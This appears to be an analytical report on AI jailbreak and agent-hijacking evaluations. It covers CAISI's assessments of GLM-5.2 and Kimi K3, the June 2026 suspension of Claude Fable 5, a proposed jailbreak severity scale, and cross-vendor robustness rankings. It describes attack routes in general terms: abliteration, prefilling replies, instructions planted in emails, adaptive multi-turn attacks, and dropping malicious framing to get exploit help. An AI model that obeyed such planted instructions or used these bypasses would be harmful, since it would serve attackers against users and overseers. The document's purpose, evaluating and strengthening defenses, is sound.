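The difference in access probably doesn't explain most of the jailbreak gap, because gpt-oss also has open weights. If the 8% is a plain average over all four US models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. Ticong's range of 5% to 12% for the US models also suggests that gpt-oss's figure was low. An open model can apparently resist a common jailbreak much better than DeepSeek's did, so much of the gap must come from how the developers trained their models. A separate score for gpt-oss would have made this much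 clearer.

### The GLM-5.2 assessment

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its results on safeguards were mixed. The closed American models in the safeguard and security tests were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI also tested two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

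| Test | Attack | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking, public attacks | Best of 31 for each model, attacker task and route | Never hijacked |
| Agent hijacking, automated red-teaming | Developed against each model, for one task and one route | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models |
| Malicious cyber requests | None, then the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most requests both times |
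| Exploit development | None | No refusals on 10 tasks |
| Sensitive biology questions | None, then public jailbreaks | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than US models |

In the hijacking tests, an agent worked with simulated emails, calendars and documents, any of which could contain the planted instructions. CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the best public attack against each model, then measured that attack's success on another set. This imitates an attacker who practices before the real attempt, and it keeps a lucky result on the first set from inflating the final score.

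CAISI also picked the best jailbreak for each model in the cyber test, but it doesn't mention a separate practice set there. If it chose and scored the jailbreaks on the same 30 requests, the success rates are somewhat too high. For example, if all 30 jailbreaks really worked 10% of the time and their results were independent, the best one would appear to work on about 22% of the requests by luck. Any such bias would make GLM-5.2 look less robust than it is, so its low success rate is fairly convincing evidence that it resists these public jailbreaks.

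The jailbreaks also tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to cyber requests less detailed, and a vague answer isn't much use to an attacker. CAISI measured detail by counting the relevant keywords in each answer, and used automated graders to judge whether the model had fully complied. The biology test also measures compliance and detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on exploit development, refusing none of the 10 tasks in ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome bugs that Anthropic and OpenAI also use. These tasks ask an agent to build an exploit without openly malicious framing, whereas the 30 cyber requests each stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, which gave the model an obvious reason to refuse. With only 10 tasks, the result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence. But it suggests that an attacker often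 wouldn't need a jailbreak and could just leave out the reason for the request.

### Comparing a bare model with a deployed system

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, but it accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through APIs. The safeguards around the models depended on the kind of test.

| Kind of test in the GLM-5.2 assessment | Chinese models | Closed US models |
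|---|---|---|
| Skill at cyberattacks and other tasks | Refusal training only | Refusal training only |
| Jailbreaks, refusals and hijacking | Refusal training only | Refusal training and the developer's public safeguards, including any classifiers |

The robustness tests therefore compared a bare model with a deployed system. Opus 4.8 might answer fewer biology questions than GLM-5.2 because Anthropic trained it to refuse more of them, because a classifier stopped the answers, or both. To separate these causes, CAISI could have repeated the safeguard tests with the American models' classifiers off, as in its capability tests. It could also have put a similar classifier around GLM-5.2.

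However, the comparison is the right one for a company choosing between Opus 4.8 through an API and GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The API includes classifiers, but a company that downloads GLM-5.2 has to add its own. Testing the American models without their classifiers would be fairer to Z.ai's training but less relevant to this choice.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 is less relevant to people who use the model through Z.ai's website or API, where Z.ai may run additional safeguards. CAISI did not test Z.ai's API or any other company's hosted version, and it warns that results there could differ, especially for security and safeguards. It chose a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. This makes the tested model closer to the one in Z.ai's product, but the test doesn't include any safeguards Z.ai adds.

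CAISI's tests measure how well models resist jailbreak prompts, but anyone who hosts an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards even if it resists those prompts well. For example, they can use abliteration, which alters the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

An attacker who runs a model may not need to alter its weights, because they can write the start of its reply. This was enough for FAR.AI to get past nearly all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals. GLM-5.2 may react differently, but its good score against 30 public jailbreaks is poor evidence of how well it would resist an attacker with this much control. The score is more relevant to people who can only send prompts to a copy that someone else runs.

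This caveat matters much less for hijacking. The person running the agent is the victim and has no reason to remove its defenses, and the hijacker usually can't change the weights. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 without further training should get roughly the resistance that CAISI measured, at least against the same attacks and with similar tools.

For misuse, the help an attacker can get from each model may be a more useful comparison. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, but the latter two were both tested with their classifiers off, a configuration the public can't use. If the classifiers stop most exploit work, an attacker could get further with GLM-5.2 even though it is the weaker model.

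### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later and was updated on August 12. It reports no jailbreak or hijacking rates. Its only finding about safeguards is that K3's did not prevent the model from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

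The institutes again turned off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The exact ExploitBench scores and GLM-5.2's result in the second row come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The whole network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, although the simulated network had no active defenders.

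The table compares skill, so the American models' higher scores don't mean they are easier to misuse. In Anthropic's own test, Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged almost every ExploitBench run when nobody was trying to get past them. For an attacker who can't break such safeguards, K3, which scored 32.2%, may be more useful than a model whose higher score depends on switching them off. To measure this difference, the institutes would have had to run the American models again with their public safeguards on.

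Access to K3 also seems to have differed from access to GLM-5.2. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights by July 27, four days after the institutes first published their results, so the institutes can't have started with weights that anyone could download. They say that K3's hosting setup limited which tests they could run, but they don't give enough detail to show whether they used Moonshot's own service. If they did, the finding on safeguards applies to that service as well as to the model.

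GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also rose from 21.4% in CAISI's assessment of that model to 24.4% in its assessment of K3. CAISI had reported an error of 0.9 points for the earlier score, so chance doesn't explain the difference well. Small changes to the setup or scoring may have caused it, which is a reason not to mix scores from the two assessments.

### How tuned attacks change a score

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* had already shown in January 2025 how much a hijacking score depends on the attacks used. It describes tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test suite with four simulated settings (a workspace, travel, Slack and banking). The updated model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded against it 11% of the time.

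CAISI and UK red-teamers then developed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had held back, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about a particular agent to hijack it.

The rate rose more than sevenfold between the two tests, even though the model was the same. A 12-fold gap between two models could therefore depend heavily on whether the attacks suited one of them better. The DeepSeek result may still be right, but attacks tuned separately to each model would provide much better evidence. The same caution applies to GLM-5.2's perfect score against 31 public attacks.

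CAISI's automated red-teaming of GLM-5.2 addresses this problem. The system searched for attacks against each model separately in five independent runs, and CAISI compared the best success rates after the same number of candidate attacks. The American closed models still did best, and GLM-5.2 still beat the other open models. But this test covered only one attacker task and one way of planting instructions, so it can't show whether this ranking would hold across all 12 combinations in the public-attack test.

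The 2025 study also found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate across five attacker tasks from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been almost 100%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. The average also combined tasks of very different severity. One was sending a harmless email, and another was stealing a user's five largest cloud files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, since a low success rate on the most harmful task may matter more than a high one on the least harmful.

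### Whether the choice of models serves national policy

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they made clear that American AI dominates. CAISI was more careful, writing that including a model did not mean it was claiming the model was superior and that the measurements had known limitations, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

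In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a political "hit piece" meant to protect American companies. He makes uncensored models, so he has an interest in how governments treat open-weight models. He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak but attributes this to less spending on safety training. He objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce, and that it left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have been just as weak.

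The last objection is only partly right, because CAISI did include gpt-oss. Private benchmarks do prevent others from checking the results, but they also prevent developers from training on the questions. CAISI could make the results easier to check by giving independent researchers confidential access to the benchmarks.

The choice of American models seems a more serious problem. The closed reference models in both the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 tests came only from OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk pointed out that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than the Claude and GPT models, so an American average that included Grok and Gemini might be much worse. CAISI's "U.S. models" are better understood as models from two unusually well-defended developers.

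Other critics have questioned CAISI's capability scores. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, argued that weak agent software had made DeepSeek look worse at programming than it was. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, found that DeepSeek V4's large deficit depended on three of nine benchmarks, one of them private to CAISI. These objections don't affect the jailbreak rates, though the software around an agent could also affect how easily it is hijacked.

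CAISI's conduct is good evidence against the charge that it picks results to suit a policy. It committed to its benchmarks before testing V4, and it reproduced some of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. For GLM-5.2, it published the favorable hijacking result, which fits poorly with CNAS's claim that Chinese safeguards are "consistently weak". CNAS openly wants the United States to go on the offensive against Chinese AI developers, but CAISI's measurements don't depend on that aim.

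There are also practical reasons to test Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Americans already use them widely and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their security. Z.ai had published no safeguard or agent-security results for GLM-5.2, whereas American developers report at least some in their system cards.

None of this explains why CAISI's published comparisons leave out Grok and Gemini. Its agreements with xAI and Google DeepMind also cover assessments after release, so it could ask to run the same cyber requests and hijacking attacks on their public models. Comparing those models' results with GLM-5.2's would show how much of the gap is between countries and how much is between developers.

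## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

CAISI's published comparisons have no legal force, but another Commerce Department agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can restrict exports. In June 2026, BIS used that power in response to a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for the model. It had to withdraw the model three days after release, although nobody has publicly shown that this claim was false.

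### From release to suspension and back

| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing partners |
| June 9–11 | Pliny the Liberator posts screenshots of an apparent jailbreak |
| June 11, evening | Amazon tells administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers found |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
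| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | Commerce allows selected organizations to use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The times given for June 12 come from Anthropic's statement that day and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources on both sides.

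BIS used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an extra license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed this license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

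Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restrictions in two steps. In a June 26 letter, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The second letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity, and work with the government on how it releases future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. None of the reported conditions sets a level of robustness, so other developers can't learn from them how hard their own models must be to jailbreak.

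### What each side said

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on June 9, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with his concerns. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it is less likely to have acted only to hurt a competitor.

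David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call was a demand to take the model down, with no details of the problem. The two accounts may differ less than they appear to, because Amodei reportedly argued on the phone that the bypass was narrow, and officials may have taken that as a refusal.

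The accounts differ much more on what the jailbreak unlocked. Fox Business, citing administration officials, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the underlying model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic said it knew of one report, in which the model identified a few simple vulnerabilities. Axios also reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials, but not that each had found its own jailbreak.

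Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. If one of these motives was decisive, a clearer description of the jailbreak would not have prevented the order.

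### What Amazon's report showed

Katie Moussouris, a software vulnerability specialist, has given the most detailed outside account of Amazon's unpublished report, which Anthropic showed her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She concluded that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work and that nobody had bypassed its guardrails. Anthropic's choice of her as a reader is a reason for some caution, but she also sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department.

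On June 12, Anthropic mentioned only the identification of known, minor vulnerabilities. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that such proof-of-concept code was the main worry (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

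This is good evidence that an attacker would have gained nothing from the answers in Amazon's report, but it is weaker evidence about the technique. If researchers try a technique only on flaws that a small model can also exploit, they can't learn whether it would work on harder ones. To find out, someone would have to try it on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it described no such test.

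Anthropic also classed the finding as minor, meaning that it reached only the safety margin of probably harmless requests. That description fits the vulnerability searches better than the exploit code, because the classifier scope Anthropic published in July listed exploit development among the high-risk activities to block. Defenders also write exploit code to test their patches, so the case is borderline. But the classifiers may well have missed something they were supposed to catch, even if the miss did no harm.

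Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block this behavior would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique almost every time, but the company conceded that it also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic relaxed its rules on vulnerability searches in September, with Fable 5.1.

### Why "no universal jailbreak" did not reassure officials

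Amazon's report didn't contradict Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and its outside testers had already found a few, as SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* noted. But the claim doesn't address how much damage the worst narrow jailbreak could do. A narrow jailbreak that reveals one unknown flaw in software that banks use might be worse than a universal one that reveals only textbook material.

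It also reports that a search found nothing, which doesn't guarantee that there is nothing to find. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The proof implies that some prompt will always get through, but not that one method will work on most tasks, so it leaves open whether every model has a universal jailbreak.

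The two sides also seem to have judged the risk differently. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had released, which was very little. The government seems to have looked at what the model could do without safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government saw no comparable threat in other models because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, any gap in the safeguards is a warning, since nobody knows at first how far it extends. The focus on capability may also explain why AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April led to no export order, though OpenAI did update that model's safeguards afterward.

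In its June 12 statement, Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That is probably true of a rule covering every model, because every model has narrow jailbreaks. A rule limited to models at Mythos's level would have affected only Anthropic in June. By September, it would probably have covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra too, so Anthropic's objection would have applied to both companies.

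### What the public can check

| Evidence | What is public |
|---|---|
| The order of June 12 | Descriptions by Anthropic and lawyers |
| Amazon's report | Descriptions by Anthropic and Moussouris |
| Findings by five other companies | Nothing beyond officials' claims |
| The government's evaluation of the risk | Nothing beyond officials' statements |
| Tests on less capable models | Anthropic's summary |
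| CAISI's tests of the safeguards | One sentence from Anthropic |
| Chinese access | Anonymous claims |

The government had not released the order when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the order, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. Their letter is better evidence of how useful the model was to defenders than of what Amazon found.

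Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

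Anthropic, however, wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI appears to have published nothing on this, so the only source for the judgment is Anthropic, which did not report how many hours the researchers spent, what tasks they attempted or what access they had. If Kessler and Anthropic are both right, CAISI's researchers thought highly of safeguards that other officials were treating as an emergency. CAISI may have tested the safeguards only after the order, or its earlier assessment may have covered what the model could do and not how hard it was to jailbreak.

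CAISI may have stayed silent because officials told it to. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. But CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and helped write the one on Kimi K3 two weeks later. The instruction may have applied only to American models, or officials may have dropped it.

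### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scorer adds up four measures.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. It gets the top score of 4 if the output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
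- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

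The total sets a minimum level, which scorers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow technique reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software.

In one hypothetical jailbreak, a hired tester works for weeks to make a model exploit one known flaw, then reports the jailbreak privately. It would save a skilled attacker a little time. In another, someone posts a short prompt that gets expert-level help with many kinds of attack.

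| Measure | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low, but above zero | 4 |
| Breadth | 0 | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | Highest |
| Discoverability | 0 | Highest |
| Level | Probably CJS-1 | CJS-4 |

The second resembles one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4, which Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The first would drop to CJS-0 if a freely available model could write the same exploit.

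On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, because other models could do the same work. The administration said the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, which would put the finding near the top of the scale. The scale alone couldn't have settled the dispute in June, but it would have focused the argument on whether the technique unlocked any ability that other tools didn't already have, which both sides could test.

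### Whether two scores can be compared

Capability gain depends on when a jailbreak is scored. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Scoring by date makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a score means little without its date and a list of the tools in the baseline. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, so a serious jailbreak could fall to CJS-0 within a year even if nobody fixes it.

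The draft also doesn't settle whether the baseline includes other models that someone has jailbroken. If it does, one developer's poor safeguards would lower the severity of jailbreaks at every other developer.

Scores from two developers measure risk and could mislead readers about robustness. A jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a weak model may score 0 on capability gain, so its developer could truthfully report no critical jailbreaks. Discoverability also depends on what the finder does, so a company whose testers sign confidentiality agreements may get lower scores for the same technique than one whose testers publish it.

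The draft doesn't assign the scoring to anyone outside the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but point out that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand red teaming. They want an independent expert to hear appeals and, eventually, a third party to do the scoring.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published a few days before Anthropic's draft, would have CAISI and the National Security Agency score jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each attack, try it on other developers' models, and judge its universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released material is) and diffusion (how many people can use it). Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's scale, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that lasts through a longer conversation or an agent's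 long task. Government scoring would remove the developers' conflict of interest, but after the June suspension some companies might doubt that the agencies were neutral, especially if the agencies didn't publish their reasons.

Resilient Cyber objects that the scale ignores where a model runs, so jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot could get the same score as jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's servers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, has a similar weakness, and the US cybersecurity agency recently stopped basing federal patching deadlines on it. Resilient Cyber would prefer that the work move to OWASP, a software-security organization with its own scoring system. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, but this doesn't affect the concern about companies scoring themselves.

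Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. Anthropic didn't name OpenAI among its partners, and OpenAI used its own criteria to judge jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 uses the word "critical", presumably to mean CJS-4. No revised draft seems to have appeared by early December.

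## Which access each source tested, and how the rankings change

In most of the tests covered so far, the attacker writes prompts and sends them through an API. The table compares nine of the main sources. "Tested" means at least one misuse or hijacking test gave attackers that kind of access or used that setting. "Not stated" means the published description leaves this unclear.

| Source | Consumer app | API | Prefill | Fine-tuning service | Weights | Agent setting | Adaptive attacks | Production safeguards |
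|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 card | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not stated | Not tested | Tested | Tested | On and off |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | Tested | Tested | Not stated | Not stated | Not tested | Tested | Tested | On and off |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | Not stated | Tested | Not stated | Not stated | Not tested | Tested | Tested | On and off |
| Gray Swan, 2025 agent challenge | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | Tested | Not stated |
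| Gray Swan, hijacking competition | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | Tested | Off |
| FAR.AI, leaderboard | Not tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | On |
| AISI, *Trends Report* | Not stated | Tested | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Tested | On |
| CAISI, DeepSeek evaluation | Not stated | Tested | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Tested | Not stated | Not stated |
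| CAISI, GLM-5.2 assessment | Not tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | Tested | On for US models only |

Gray Swan's platform counts as a consumer app here. In the weights column, "tested" would mean that someone altered the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights but attacked it only with text, so its test doesn't count as a weights test.

API access, agents and adaptive attacks each appear in seven of the nine rows. Only one source tested prefill, and none clearly tested a fine-tuning service or altered weights.

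A missing test matters more when customers have the access it would cover. Customers can't download Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and recent Claude models don't allow prefilling, so the lack of those tests matters less for these models. The lack of a fine-tuning test is more serious where customers can buy a fine-tuning service. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so its largest gap is the lack of a test with access to the weights.

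The table also makes coverage look better than it is, because the entries in one row often come from different tests. For example, CAISI used adaptive attacks on GLM-5.2 only in its hijacking tests, and Anthropic's prefill result is for Mythos 5, not for Fable 5 protected by its classifiers.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a newer benchmark from an industry consortium, covers the same well-studied area. It assumes an attacker who sends one prompt and sees the reply. It excludes adaptive attacks over several turns and anything that requires changing how the model was trained. Its main strength is that it sends each request in both original and altered forms, so readers can see how much the jailbreak adds.

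### Single messages and conversations

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models through their APIs, without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. They sent each model 2,006 single adversarial prompts. They also attacked each model an average of about 466 times in conversations where the attacker could adapt to its replies. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and therefore has an interest in showing that models need more protection. The table gives the attack success rates for some of the models.

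| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were almost tied on single messages. In conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. GPT-5.4 did better than at least one of the five Claude models on single messages but worse than all five in conversations.

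Chance can't explain differences this large, though it could explain some of the smaller ones. With about 466 attacks per model, the 95% intervals in conversations are roughly 5% to 10% for Nova 2 Lite and 8% to 14% for Opus 4.5, so it is uncertain which did better.

It is also unclear how much of the change in order comes from the conversations themselves. An attacker who can continue after a refusal should do at least as well on the same request, yet success rates for all three Nova models were 26 to 35 percentage points lower in the conversations. One likely reason is that the requests differed: the single messages worked best for hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, while the conversations worked especially well for requests about murder. Cisco also measured success per attack, and conversations averaged 4.8 attacks each, so the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually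 succeeded could be much higher than the rates in the table. To isolate the effect of adapting, Cisco would have to use the same requests in both tests and count success in the same way.

The result for Grok's reasoning setting is easier to interpret because the model and the test stayed the same. Turning reasoning on lowered the attack success rate in conversations by 44.83 points, which moved Grok from the highest rate of the 15 to the third highest, below Gemini 3 Pro. This is a good reason to state the reasoning setting in any ranking. Gray Swan turned reasoning off by default in its hijacking competition, so models that customers normally use with reasoning on might have placed better there with it on.

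Grok and Gemini also swap ranks in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On ordinary safety benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers 88.06% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 66.60%, the lowest of five language models. Under jailbreak attacks, Grok came second with 46.39%, ahead of Gemini with 41.17%. However, Ma and colleagues describe Grok as last or nearly last on every measure, which contradicts their own figures. The result is weak evidence unless they clarify which is right.

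Some differences between models persist across many kinds of attack. Cisco divided its conversations into five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. The attacks' average success rate ranged from about 20% to 30% across strategies, but within every strategy the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. Grok without reasoning did badly on all five. A different mix of strategies might reorder models with similar scores, but it would be unlikely to rank Grok among the most robust models.

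### Two very different results for GPT-5.6

0DIN is Mozilla's bug-bounty program for AI, which rewards people who report jailbreaks. It is also a security vendor that offers companies a security scanner and information about new threats. In late July 2026, 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* reported an attack success rate of 36% for GPT-5.6 (617 of 1,697 attempts). The same month, FAR.AI reported no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol.

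The tests may not have used the same model, because 0DIN lists only "GPT-5.6", which comes in at least three variants: Sol, Terra and Luna. In Anthropic's results, quoted by Schneier, the chance of hijacking an agent within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. These figures cover hijacking, not jailbreaks, but they show that the variants can differ a lot. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from another security vendor, avoids this ambiguity by listing Terra and Luna as separate models.

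The two sources may also have tested different harm areas. FAR.AI tested weapons, explosives and cyberattacks, while 0DIN doesn't break down the attempts in its ranking by subject. 0DIN has published several jailbreaks related to chemistry, so there is probably some overlap.

The two results could both be right, even for the same model and harms, because they use different success criteria. 0DIN reports the share of its attempts that worked. FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it works on more than 75% of the goals in a domain. If every attack worked on 36% of the goals, the average success rate would be 36% and FAR.AI would find no universal jailbreaks.

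0DIN's attacks were also more likely to work. People discovered all of them, and 0DIN checked each one before counting it, so every attack had presumably worked on at least one model, whereas FAR.AI's program assembled most of its attacks at random. 0DIN separately scores the severity of individual jailbreaks, based partly on how easily someone can adapt them to other subjects. A ranking based on that part of the score would be closer to FAR.AI's.

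GPT-5.6's 36% is also hard to compare with 0DIN's other results. GPT-5.4 had the same rate, but from 1,385 attempts. If GPT-5.6's larger set included all of those plus 312 new ones, between 305 and 617 of the original attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, so its rate on GPT-5.4's set could be anywhere from 22% to 45%.

The ranking also changes quickly. A few days earlier, GPT-5.6 was not among 0DIN's five most vulnerable models. By September 10, it was outside the top five again, although a success rate of only 14% was now enough for fifth place. 0DIN doesn't say whether it retested the model or removed it. The average success rate across all models fell from 18.0% to 7.2% over the same period, while GPT-5.4's result did not change. Much of that fall probably reflects changes in which models were listed.

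Given these differences, 0DIN's and FAR.AI's results on GPT-5.6 don't contradict each other. To show a conflict, someone would have to run 0DIN's attacks on Sol with FAR.AI's goals and threshold.

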